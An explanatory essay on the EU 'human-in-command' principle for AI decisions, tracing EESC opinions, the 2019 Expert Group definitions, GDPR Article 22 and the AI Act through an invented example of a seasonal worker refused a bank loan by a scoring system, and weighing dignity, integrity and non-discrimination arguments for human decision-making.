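# Human-in-command AI: dignity, integrity and non-discrimination in automated decisions

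## What human-in-command means

Human-in-command is the principle that people decide whether, when and how to use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, answer for its wider effects, and can overrule it. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, trade unions and other civil society organisations and advises the European Union's institutions, put the principle forward in 2017. An expert group appointed by the European Commission defined it in 2019. Neither the EESC's proposal nor the group's definition is legally binding. The principle matters most when a decision changes someone's circumstances, as when a bank refuses a loan or a welfare office stops a benefit.

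### Four points in one loan decision

In an invented example, Joana Pires, a self-employed sound technician, asks her bank for a €15,000 loan to refit a workshop. The bank assesses loan applications with a scoring system bought from a software firm. The system estimates from her account history that there is a 9% chance she will fail to repay. The bank's limit is 6%, so she receives a refusal within a minute. Pires has never missed a payment, but she works at festivals in summer and earns almost nothing in winter. The firm built the system mainly from the records of salaried customers, for whom three months without income usually means a lost job.

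People could take command of this decision at four points. The first is adoption, when someone at the bank chose to buy the system and let it handle loans of this size. Before signing, a manager could have asked how the system scores people with seasonal income, then kept those customers' applications out of it or turned the product down.

The decision on the case itself comes next, when a loan officer sees the score and the file together before the bank answers. An officer who notices five good summers in a row can lend despite the score if the bank gives them the time and authority to do so.

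Review comes after the refusal, when Pires complains and someone at the bank takes a fresh look at her application. It can correct the decision in her case, though perhaps not before the workshop goes to another tenant, and it doesn't help customers who never complain.

In supervision, an analyst monitors the system in use, looking at thousands of results at once, and probably never opens Pires's file. The analyst can find patterns, for example that the bank refuses self-employed applicants twice as often as it did before, or women more often than men with the same repayment record. The remedy is to change or suspend the system, which helps future applicants.

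A bank can do well at one of these points and badly at the rest. An attentive officer can help Pires without fixing the fault in the system. Adoption determines whether the other points exist at all. If the bank sets up the system to send letters automatically, no officer reviews the score before a refusal goes out, and if it keeps no figures on whom it refuses, the analyst has nothing to examine.

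### The Committee's opinion of 2017

The Committee adopted its own-initiative opinion on AI on 31 May 2017, by 159 votes to 3 with 14 abstentions. The rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Committee's Workers' Group. Paragraph 1.6 of the Official Journal version, which in Polish is the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), recommends a human-in-command approach, in which AI develops responsibly, safely and usefully, machines remain machines, and people are able to keep control of them at all times. In the EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), the Dutch draft that the Committee's internal market section had approved on 4 May, people keep control rather than only being able to. This may be just a translator's choice, but the difference matters for Pires, because her bank was able to control its scoring system throughout and nobody did.

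In the EESC's press statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller used the phrase to mean more than technical control. She said people should decide "if, when and how" AI enters everyday life, including which tasks to hand over and how transparent a system has to be. She argued that people should also decide whether they want AI to provide care or make medical decisions, and whether to accept AI that may endanger their safety, privacy or autonomy. In the loan case, technical control means that the bank's staff can stop or correct the scoring system. Muller's sense also covers the prior question of whether a bank or a society wants software to decide who may borrow.

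Some of the opinion's later paragraphs develop this wider sense. The Committee named mortgage applications, policing and insurance as fields in which AI systems' decisions increasingly affect people's lives. It asked for systems whose workings people can understand, check and explain afterwards. It also wanted Europe to establish which decisions may be left to AI, which may not, and when a person should or must step in. In 2021 it returned to this question and demanded that some decisions stay human. The opinion also applied "human-in-command" on a much smaller scale, to the workplace, where it said workers should help develop the systems they work with so that they keep enough autonomy and control. So even in the founding text, the term covers both a society's choice about a technology and an employee's control over a tool, and Pires's loan officer could have control over the lending system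 even if nobody had decided whether AI should be used for such decisions.

In the same statement, Muller called for European norms and standards for AI, comparable to those for food and household appliances, and for a European ethical code to keep AI systems compatible with human dignity, integrity, freedom, cultural and gender diversity, and fundamental human rights. The opinion adds privacy to this list. The list does not name non-discrimination, but the Committee addresses it when discussing data, warning that people wrongly take data to be objective by definition, when data can contain errors and reflect cultural, gender and other prejudices. The Committee's proposed standards would cover safety, transparency, comprehensibility, explainability and ethical values. They would be used to verify, validate and monitor systems, so a manager considering a scoring system could test it against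 them before buying it.

The Committee insisted that a person or an organisation must answer for what a system does, and it opposed any form of legal personality for robots or AI. Liability law makes people careful because they may have to pay for the damage, and the Committee expected that effect to weaken if the machine itself became liable. Muller later connected command with explanation as well, according to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. She thought a human being should decide where the risk is high, perhaps with a machine's help. Elsewhere a machine could decide, but only if a human being could explain the reasons for its decision. By that test, Pires's bank would have to either put an officer in charge of her application or have someone who could tell her what produced the 9%.

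In January 2019 the EESC repeated the principle in stronger terms in a position paper on AI for Europe. It wrote that a human-in-command approach "should be guaranteed" and asked that consumers be protected against automated decisions that may erode ethical principles and human rights.

### Three definitions from 2019

The Commission had announced an expert group on AI in March 2018. According to EU Reporter, Muller welcomed the plan as fully taking up what the Committee had asked for nine months earlier. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published a first draft of its ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's summary page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements and gives human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command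 approaches as ways to achieve oversight. The Commission defined these approaches in a footnote to *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper published the same day as the final guidelines.

Human-in-the-loop means "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". In the loan case, an officer reads Pires's file, and every other applicant's, before the bank sends an answer. According to the same definition, this is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. A bank that adopts this approach can no longer answer in one minute and has to pay for the officers' hours.

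Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and that they monitor its operation. Here the bank's analysts would ask the software firm during development to include more self-employed customers in the data, and would track refusals once the system runs, but nobody would read Pires's application. Later writers often keep only the monitoring. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes a system that operates independently while people watch its performance and intervene when something looks wrong, and recommends this arrangement for low-risk uses.

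Human-in-command is the broadest of the definitions. It combines the capability to oversee everything the system does, along with its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and "the ability to decide when and how to use the system" in each situation. The Expert Group says such decisions can include not using the system in a given situation, setting how much discretion people have while using it, or ensuring that they can override its decisions. Pires's bank would be in command in this sense if its management had asked how automated scoring affects people with irregular incomes, sent their applications to loan officers, and given those officers the power to lend despite a low score.

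Of the three approaches, only human-in-command includes the choice not to use a system. An officer in the loop can set aside the score for Pires but has to start from a score. An analyst on the loop can ask for a better model, but the bank will still use a model. If the fault lies in scoring seasonal workers from their monthly income at all, rather than in one result or setting, the sensible remedy is to stop scoring them, and someone must have the power to order that.

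As the Commission's policy paper defines it, human-in-command includes setting the amount of human discretion, and therefore deciding whether there will be a human in the loop. So a bank in command may well choose either of the other two approaches, although the paper presents all three as alternatives. The Commission adds that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. If no officer will read Pires's file, the bank owes her more care before it buys the system.

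The human-in-command definition has two gaps that matter for Pires. It describes a capability and an ability, and an organisation can have both for years without using either. It also does not say who holds the command. Muller spoke of what "we" want AI to do, which seems to mean citizens and their parliaments, but in the loan case the natural reading is the bank's management. None of the definitions puts Pires in command of anything. She can get a person to act only by complaining, and the definitions cover review on complaint only as part of the general power to override.

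The term's meaning has also narrowed in use. Kandikatla and Radeljić at one point describe human-in-command as governance in which people keep ultimate authority over a system's objectives. In their worked example, however, a researcher reviews an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial and approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. By the Expert Group's definitions, that is much closer to a human in the loop. This shift in meaning is easy to make, but it would let a bank call itself human-in-command because an officer confirms each loan applicant's score, even if nobody there had ever asked whether to score applicants by machine.

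The Committee's reply to the Commission, *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (EESC, 2019), partly took the same direction. The Committee adopted it that October by 198 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. It supported human oversight of machines and insisted that people "have to retain the freedom to decide differently from the AI system", which is the power to overrule it. The power to do without the system is less clear in the reply, although the Committee wanted employers to inform and consult workers when introducing systems that change how work is organised, which would give workers a say at the point of adoption. The Committee also doubted that oversight would be enough to show who is responsible, and asked for rules that assign responsibility to natural persons or legal entities.

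Since then, people who disagree on much else have used the phrase. When the EESC adopted a later opinion on AI by 142 votes to 103, its Employers' Group invoked the human-in-command principle in a counter-opinion that argued existing law was sufficient. Global Government Forum's *EU advisory body calls for transparent approach to AI in public services* reports that the Committee has also asked for the principle to be guaranteed in public services. Endorsing the principle commits a bank or a ministry to little until someone specifies when a person must act and what that person may change.

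### The legal vocabulary

The term "human-in-command" does not appear in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the AI Act, the two EU laws most directly relevant to a case like Pires's.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) ranks above both. It collects people's rights in the EU in a single text and has had the same legal rank as the EU treaties since 2009. Article 1 protects human dignity, Article 3 protects the integrity of the person, and Article 21 prohibits discrimination. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. It affects a private bank mostly through other laws, which courts interpret in light of the Charter.

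The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, governs the processing of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person (the data subject, here Pires). The controller, here the bank, is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A legal effect changes the person's legal position, and a similarly significant effect is about as serious, as a refused loan can be. The person may then ask for what the GDPR calls "human intervention".

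The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to how dangerous their use is. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. In the loan case the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer, so the bank has one role under each law. If the bank had built the system itself, it would also be the provider. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which are used for purposes that the legislators listed as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, hiring and welfare. The Act allows a bank to score loan applicants under certain conditions and leaves the bank to decide whether to do so. The Act uses the term "human oversight". One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, cites the Expert Group's guidelines and adopts their idea of AI as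 a tool that serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and stays under appropriate human control, but it does not mention the three approaches.

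## Why human dignity and integrity are said to require it

Article 1 of the Charter reads: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." It does not mention machines, so anyone who wants to derive a duty of human decision-making from it has to add some steps. In its simplest form the argument runs like this:

1. Everyone must respect human dignity, without exception.
2. Anyone who treats a person as a mere object violates that person's dignity.
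3. An organisation that lets a machine alone decide something important about a person treats that person as a mere object.
4. Therefore a human being must take such decisions.

European lawyers broadly accept that dignity is absolute. The Charter lets legislators limit most rights if the limits are justified and proportionate, but on the usual reading it allows no limits on the right to dignity in Article 1. The rule against treating people as objects, which comes from German constitutional law, is also well established. It is more doubtful that automated decisions break this rule. Defenders of that claim object that a machine judges people as members of a statistical class, that it cannot answer for its decisions, or that it gives people no hearing. Each objection would require a human being at a different point in a case like that of Joana Pires, the sound technician whose bank refused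 her a loan.

### The object formula

German lawyers call the rule against treating people as objects the "object formula". Günter Dürig, a professor of constitutional law, gave it its best-known wording in the 1950s, drawing on Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never use a human being merely as a means. In Dürig's view, dignity suffers when others reduce a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity.

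In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The judges described people in the passengers' position as "treated as objects and at the same time deprived of their rights" (translated in Huq 2020, *A Right to a Human Decision*). The defence minister would have given the order to fire, so the court found the violation in a human decision. The same court had warned in 1970 that asking whether someone is treated as an object gives only a general direction, because people are often objects of the law in the sense that they must obey it whatever their interests.

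To extend the formula from shooting down a plane to refusing a loan, someone has to show what the machine contributes to the wrong. In *Digital Humanism*, the legal scholars Celeste and De Gregorio try to show this by arguing that human beings are too complex and unpredictable to be reduced to machine-readable data. Even if a machine one day understood 99.9% of human nature, they write, the law should protect the remaining 0.1%. They recall the concentration camps, where the Nazis reduced prisoners to serial numbers, and the post-war constitutions that put dignity first in response. The 1947 constitution of Bremen, a German city-state, places the human being above technology and machines.

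Dignity comes first in the Charter because of that history, but the history is less relevant to credit scoring. The crime was what the camps did to the people they numbered, and banks have long given their customers numbers without harming them. A loan officer with twenty minutes and a file does not fully understand Joana Pires either.

### From French law to Article 22

Celeste and De Gregorio trace the European rule on automated decisions to France in 1974, when the deputy Pierre-Bernard Cousté proposed a commission to oversee the use of computers. A government bill followed in 1976. It would have forbidden courts and authorities to judge human behaviour solely by automated data processing, and it gave everyone a right to know and contest the data and logic used against them.

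Parliament's law committee then made the rule stricter for courts. Under the act of January 1978, no court decision that involved judging human behaviour could rest even partly on automated processing that described someone's profile or personality. Public authorities and private bodies could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The committee wanted court decisions to stay "certainly fallible, but essentially human", and thought people should not escape the responsibility of judging one another. French law is still stricter for judges than for everyone else.

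No other European country's data protection law had a rule of this kind before the EU adopted one in 1995. The European Commission explained the rule's purpose in 1990, when it proposed the Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. It said that powerful institutions were building extensive profiles of individuals, and that a person could lose all influence over a decision if the institution looked only at their "data shadow". In 1992 the Commission added that a human decision-maker might give a computer's result too much weight and abdicate responsibility, because the result "has an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" (quoted in Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, 2022).

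Article 15 of the Directive gave every person the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if the decisions had legal or significant effects and the processing evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Some countries implemented this as a ban and others as a right to object. According to Huq, it had little effect in practice either way. Article 22 of the GDPR largely carried the right over.

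Dignity rarely appears in this record. The French committee spoke of responsibility and the Commission of influence. Celeste and De Gregorio concede that Article 22 and its recital do not state the values behind them, and Thouvenin and colleagues call the legislators' purposes opaque. Germany's constitutional court did rely on dignity in its 1983 census ruling, which recognised a right to control one's personal data and warned of near-complete personality profiles that the person concerned cannot check. But that case was about collecting and sharing data, not about letting computers decide. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, brought dignity and automated decisions together in a treaty in 2018, when it revised its data protection convention. The revision added a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and a reference to dignity in the preamble.

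So the dignity argument is mostly a later interpretation. It may still be a good one, since a law can serve a value its drafters never wrote down, but it needs a justification that doesn't rely on what they wrote.

### Why automation alone is not the violation

The GDPR permits some fully automated decisions, for example when the person has explicitly consented. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, concludes that automation does not in itself violate human dignity, because dignity cannot be limited and the GDPR could not permit any of these decisions if they all violated it.

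The exceptions prove only what the legislators believed, because an ordinary law can breach the Charter. But rejecting the conclusion leads to an odd result. If the bank's system had lent Pires the €15,000 within a minute, it would have treated her as an object to exactly the same degree, yet hardly anyone would say that it had violated her dignity. Helbing thinks that Article 22 does not apply when a system grants a request in full, and that in practice the article mainly protects people against wrong or discriminatory results.

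Celeste and De Gregorio also ask how a law could tolerate exceptions to respect for dignity. They answer that the person can demand a "re-humanisation" of the decision by getting someone to step in afterwards. On this view, Pires gets a human being if she asks for one, but customers who never ask are still treated as objects. An absolute right should not depend on filing a complaint. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that an organisation violates people's dignity if it leaves them no human being to turn to. That claim supports review but would allow the bank to automate its first answer.

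Thouvenin and colleagues reject the object formula as a basis for Article 22 because, they argue, people still plan automated decisions and the machines follow rules that people have set or at least approved. This argument is not very convincing for a system like the one Pires's bank bought. A manager approved the product, but nobody at the bank or the software firm decided that three months without income should count against festival workers. The system derived that rule from old records.

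Their other objection is much harder to answer. Human officials also treat people as objects, and this is wrong whoever does it. The 2006 ruling on hijacked planes concerned exactly that. Thouvenin and colleagues add that even if the formula did apply, it would favour letting people choose between a machine and a human, since making that choice is acting as a subject. The object formula is therefore not enough to justify a ban on automation, and its defenders need to explain what a human decision-maker would give Pires that a machine would not.

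### Being judged as an individual

One answer is that a person can assess Pires herself, while a scoring system can only go by people who resemble her. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) distinguishes individual justice, an idea from legal philosophy, from individual fairness, a term in computer science. Individual justice requires treating people as unique and assessing them case by case. A system is individually fair if it gives similar results to people who are similar in the respects that matter for the decision. Even a perfectly fair system in this sense can fail to provide individual justice, because it generalises across everyone who has the same features.

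More data does not solve the problem. Suppose the software firm adds occupation to its system, so that it compares Pires with other sound technicians, and then adds festival work and five years of summer earnings. Each addition shrinks the comparison group and may well improve the prediction, but the system still predicts what Pires will do from what other people did.

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, which means assessing a case "without comparison to or generalization from previous cases". Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, sees a similar conflict in the courts, because law's authority has traditionally come from carefully evaluating the person before it, while a predictive algorithm's comes from patterns in a population.

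Human officials generalise too. A loan officer who trusts Pires because of her five good summers has presumably seen other borrowers with similar records repay. Without any generalisation, the officer could infer nothing about the sixth summer from the first five. Taken literally, Binns's standard would therefore rule out lending decisions by humans as well. Huq argues more broadly that good judgment often depends on sound generalisations, that designers can give an algorithm facts about the individual, and that a human being may rely only on statistics.

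A more modest version of the argument survives, which is that the officer can consider facts nobody listed in advance, such as a signed contract for next year's festivals. Huq replies that this freedom is often worthless, because the law has already fixed which facts count. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour, unlike an order to drive reasonably, leaves no room for judgment. So individual judgment matters where the rule is open, as in a test of hardship, but hardly at all where an official only has to check an age or an income. According to Helbing, German law similarly allows public authorities to fully automate a decision only if it involves no discretion and no margin of appraisal.

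Huq also accepts that statistics suit some questions better than others, and borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both beliefs may be reasonable, but only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been another colour. Huq thinks the owner's kind of evidence may be good enough for a prediction. It is a poor basis for holding someone responsible for a past act, because people have less reason to behave well if the consequences depend on what others like them usually do.

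A loan decision is a prediction, whereas stopping someone's benefit for fraud rests on a finding about the past. An office that stopped it because people with that profile often cheat would be in the laptop owner's position. Huq treats the resulting loss of deterrence as the state's problem, not the individual's. That seems hasty, since innocent claimants surely have their own interest in not being blamed for what others did. Individual judgment is therefore a stronger argument for a human decision in the fraud case than in the loan case, provided the official actually looks at the evidence.

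In the abstract of the 2022 article, Binns raises the problem of reconciling individual justice with consistency and non-discrimination, and warns that the uneven use of human judgment can itself create inequities. For example, if an officer makes time for Pires but not for the next applicant, only Pires receives individual justice.

### Being answered by someone responsible

Pires may want someone at the bank to tell her why it refused and to stand by the answer, even though she may not mind being compared with other borrowers. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Huq cites, described giving reasons as a way of showing respect for the person and opening a conversation. The French committee's 1977 concern about responsibility is also relevant because, unlike an official, a scoring system can't lose a job or face a court for a bad decision.

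Software that writes text has made this harder to determine. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan for contested unemployment benefits in Nevada. An AI tool would review the hearing transcript and evidence, recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and supply its own analysis. A human referee would then review the recommendation and either sign or revise it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

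The claimant in such a case gets reasons and a signature, which is all that this argument seems to ask for, but the reasons may have come from the tool rather than from any person. A referee who has spent five minutes on the case might struggle to defend them. Disagreeing with the tool is also more trouble for the referee than agreeing, since the agency would investigate each discrepancy.

Huq doubts that a demand for reasons can justify a right to a human decision, because human officials often give none. The US Supreme Court turns down most appeals and police officers stop people in the street without explaining why, and legislatures pass laws without agreeing on what the wording means. In Huq's view, machine decisions have reasons, which people supplied earlier when they chose the data, the features and the goal. Because these reasons are fixed in code, officials may find them harder to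 rewrite afterwards to suit the result.

The examples show that the state often fails to give reasons, not that it owes none. The point about design is better, though it does not help the bank much. The firm's reliance on salaried customers' records explains the decision to refuse Pires rather well but does not justify it. Someone still has to hear the explanation, recognise that it is a bad reason and have the power to act on it.

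That person need not have made the original decision. A named manager who chose the system, understands its limits and must answer for its mistakes could give Pires a fuller answer than a clerk who signed the letter. The bank can also be liable. The need for an answer is therefore a reason to make someone responsible for adopting the system and to have a competent person review its decisions, but it does not show that an officer must decide each application.

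### Being heard

The Commission argued in 1990 that people should be able to take part in and influence decisions that matter to them. One practical reason is that they know things the file does not contain. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who lost out on federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

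Others think a hearing has value even if it changes nothing, because people need to explain themselves and lose self-respect if nobody lets them. Huq is sceptical and argues that a hearing can itself undermine dignity. A welfare claimant may have to let a powerful stranger go through their failings, perhaps in a hurry or with a dislike of people like them. A machine does not judge anyone in that sense, and some people may find it less humiliating. Huq suggests that the wish for a human being may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which our children may not share. *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on Huq's article published by The Regulatory Review, likewise suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade in time.

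Some people would prefer the machine, which is a reason to give them the choice but does not show that Pires is wrong to want a person. Huq also admits in a footnote to having no complete response to the view that a state earns its moral claim to citizens' allegiance partly by letting them take part in its procedures, but does not find that view compelling. The two sides disagree here about what a state owes people, and figures on accuracy will not settle that disagreement.

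The technology has also changed since Huq wrote about systems that calculate a prediction from data. It made sense to object that no applicant could plead with such a system, but Nevada's tool was designed to use the transcript of what the claimant said. If being heard only means that a decision takes account of someone's words, software can now provide a version of it. Helbing takes the opposite view of the GDPR, that a person has been heard only if a human being considers what they said. The best reason for requiring a human being is probably that they can be held responsible for ignoring what was said, and that a hearing is worth little without such responsibility.

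### Huq's alternative and the replies

Huq's case also rests on a concern for everyone else the system affects. If every applicant who is refused may ask for a human decision, Catherine Taylor would use the right, but so would people whose claims the system had correctly rejected, whom Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors. Wealth, education and confidence may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case, and the official has no easy way to tell the two groups apart. When an Elizabeth wins, the money may no longer be available for someone who needs it.

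Huq's main example comes from American criminal courts. Federal sentencing guidelines worked rather like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that they could no longer bind judges. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The example is suggestive, but the judges gained a general freedom to depart from a formula, which is broader than what a loan officer does in correcting one refusal because a fact was missing.

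Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. It would include due process, privacy and equality. A system is calibrated when its estimates match what happens. For example, if it gives 100 people a 9% risk of failing to repay, about 9 of them fail to repay. Huq prefers having officials test and repair the system to correcting it one complaint at a time, because individual corrections can leave a bad system in place for longer.

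Calibration might not help Pires. Suppose 1,000 applicants receive a score of 9% and 90 of them fail to repay, as predicted, but 50 of the applicants are seasonal workers and only 1 of those fails to repay. The seasonal workers' real risk is 2%, and the bank is refusing nearly all of them by mistake even though the score is accurate overall. An analyst could find this by testing seasonal workers separately, but only if someone thought to do so. A complaint from Pires could also alert the bank.

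*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to the general regulation of systems. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) disputes the assumption that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly. It argues that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out.

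In an article that covers only the state, not private businesses such as banks, Huq also concedes that officials should not use machines for decisions that require ethical or morally charged judgments. How much this concedes depends on what counts as a moral judgment. If deciding whether a claimant deserves leniency is one, Huq and the defenders of dignity agree about many welfare cases.

The debate has not settled since. Shany (2023) tests the right to a human decision by the criteria advocates have used to justify new human rights in the past, namely moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support. These criteria are mostly descriptive, so they allow a right to win recognition before anyone has found a conclusive argument for it. In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) restate the dignity view strongly, treating personal data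 as an extension of the person and calling for firm limits on high-stakes automation that nominal consent could not lift. Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Right to a Human Decision*, arguing that the right has failed on all its aims, including the protection of dignity, and that the law should look for ways to foster human agency beyond putting humans in the loop.

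The dignity argument therefore supports less than its simplest form implies. It gives people a good claim to reach a responsible person who can change the result, and a stronger claim to a human decision when the question is about blame or hardship. It does not give Pires a right to have a loan officer handle her application from the start.

### Integrity of body and mind

Article 3 of the Charter gives everyone the right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". This means nobody may interfere with another person's body or mind without proper justification. For medicine and biology, the article's second paragraph requires free and informed consent and prohibits eugenic practices, reproductive cloning and making money from the human body as such.

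Consent leaves the decision to the person affected, so a patient can refuse an operation even if a qualified surgeon has approved it. Human-in-command, as the Commission's expert group defined it, is about the people who run a system. A hospital could have a doctor sign every treatment plan and still violate Article 3 by treating patients without their consent.

In the ethical code that the EESC called for in 2017, "integrity" is most naturally read as the integrity of the person, rather than honesty or the engineering sense of data that nobody has tampered with. The Committee placed the word between dignity and freedom in a list of principles that protect people, and the Charter protects integrity under the heading of dignity, just before its chapter on freedoms.

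On that reading, mental integrity has little to do with who signs a decision. A refusal may upset Pires, but it would upset her just as much coming from a loan officer. Her mental integrity is at stake if the bank's software, without her knowledge, detects when she is anxious or steers her into a choice she would not otherwise have made. Both concern how an organisation observes and influences people, and both can happen before a decision is made or without one.

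The AI Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, follow this logic. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. In the Commission's narrower original proposal, as Thouvenin and colleagues summarise it, the ban on manipulation covered subliminal techniques that resulted in physical or psychological harm. Under the final Act, significant financial harm can count too.

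The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals cite the weak position of workers and students, and doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The Commission reads the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. So Pires's bank may not use AI to detect frustration in the voices of its call centre staff, but it may do so with callers, under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Concern for mental integrity alone would not easily explain why the employees have this protection and Pires does not. Part of the explanation must be the bank's power over its staff.

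The Platform Work Directive, a 2024 EU law on people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, goes further in one respect. Platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban covers conclusions drawn from how a courier types or how often they turn down a job, as well as those drawn from faces and voices. Platforms also may not process private conversations, or collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

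None of these bans has an exception for human oversight. A bank cannot make a manipulative system lawful by having an employee approve each message, and a platform cannot read its couriers' moods even if a manager reviews the results. The Platform Work Directive also requires a human to make some decisions, such as closing a worker's account, but that rule is separate and has a different purpose.

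Courts have not yet worked out much of the detail. The European Court of Human Rights treats a person's physical and psychological integrity as part of their private life. According to the Council of Europe's draft *Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (March 2025), however, the Court had not yet directly addressed the impact of AI on human rights.

The link between integrity and human command is weak in decisions on individual cases, where people usually look for it. Human review can even harm integrity. To review Pires's application properly, an officer has to read months of bank statements, which may show her medical bills or whom she sends money to. Huq observes that people's sense of integrity and standing may sometimes be safer if no human examines them.

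The link is stronger at adoption, when someone can refuse to buy a system that reads emotions or exploits weaknesses. Where the law bans such a system, legislators have taken that choice away from the bank, which is command by society in Catelijne Muller's wider sense. Supervision also matters, because manipulation may show up only across many customers. Suppose the bank's app offers rejected applicants a much more expensive loan next to a false countdown clock. An analyst could compare customers who saw the clock with those who did not. The officer reviewing Pires's refusal would probably never learn about the clock, because it appeared on her phone and not in her file.

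## Deciding whether a machine may decide at all

When Joana Pires's bank was looking for a scoring system, EU law already limited which decisions it could leave to a machine. For a few decisions, the law bans the use of AI outright or requires a person to decide. It allows AI for many others, including credit scoring, if the organisation assesses the risks first. Article 22 of the GDPR adds a general restriction on leaving significant decisions to a machine alone. Within these limits, the organisation chooses whether and how to use a machine. A bank may refuse a system the law allows, or limit it, for instance by letting the software approve loans but sending every application it would reject to a loan officer.

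### The Committee's opinion of 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The EESC adopted its opinion on the draft on 22 September by 225 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Catelijne Muller was again the rapporteur. The Committee welcomed the draft's focus on health, safety and fundamental rights. But in line with its human-in-command approach, it wanted the Act to provide for certain decisions "to remain the prerogative of humans", according to the EESC's summary of the opinion, *Regulation on artificial intelligence*.

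The German version of the full text, the EESC's *KI-Verordnung* (2021), lists the fields concerned: justice, law enforcement, social services, healthcare, housing, financial services, employment and education. In these fields, the Committee meant decisions with an ethical side and legal or social effects. Pires's refusal would probably qualify, although the opinion gives no test for distinguishing ethical decisions from routine ones. It also does not specify whether a loan officer who decides "as a human" may look at a score first.

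The Committee mainly criticised the draft for assuming that AI can largely take over human decisions once it meets the requirements for its level of risk. Suppose the firm that sold Pires's bank its system had documented the data, tested the accuracy and built in a way for staff to intervene. The draft would then have let the bank use the system to refuse people without anyone having to ask whether software should do that. The criticism seems fair, because although the draft required human oversight of high-risk systems, a person who can intervene has not necessarily decided anything.

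The Committee also disliked the list of high-risk uses, because it feared that listing disputed practices would make them look normal. The EESC's press release *AI in Europe* gives examples such as using AI to score and even fire workers, and software that tracks students' eye movements during exams.

### What the final Act bans

The final Act contains no general list of decisions reserved for humans. Most of the fields the Committee named appear on the high-risk list instead. One recital states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. That recital can help courts interpret the Act, but it does not create a duty by itself. The Committee had more success with two of the Act's bans.

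The draft Act prohibited social scoring only by public authorities. The Committee asked the legislators to extend the ban to private organisations, so that nobody could use such a score to decide who gets a loan or a mortgage, and the final Act does so. It forbids AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

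Ordinary credit scoring is still legal. Muller had suggested banning scoring when the information used "is not reasonably relevant or proportionate", and the final wording is close to that. Pires's bank may score her on income and repayments, but it would very likely break the law if it lowered her score for quarrelling with her neighbours.

The Act also bans predicting that a particular person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The draft had only classed such predictions by the police as high-risk. The Committee had objected that these systems look for what a person has in common with people who have convictions, such as address, income, nationality, debts or the behaviour of friends. Someone who has done nothing suspicious then comes under suspicion because of a coincidence, which endangers the presumption of innocence. Police may still use AI to support a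 human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

The word "solely" keeps this ban narrow, since a system that also uses relevant facts about the person's conduct may fall outside it. The Committee had made the same objection to risk assessments in migration, asylum and border control, but the final Act allows many of them as high-risk uses.

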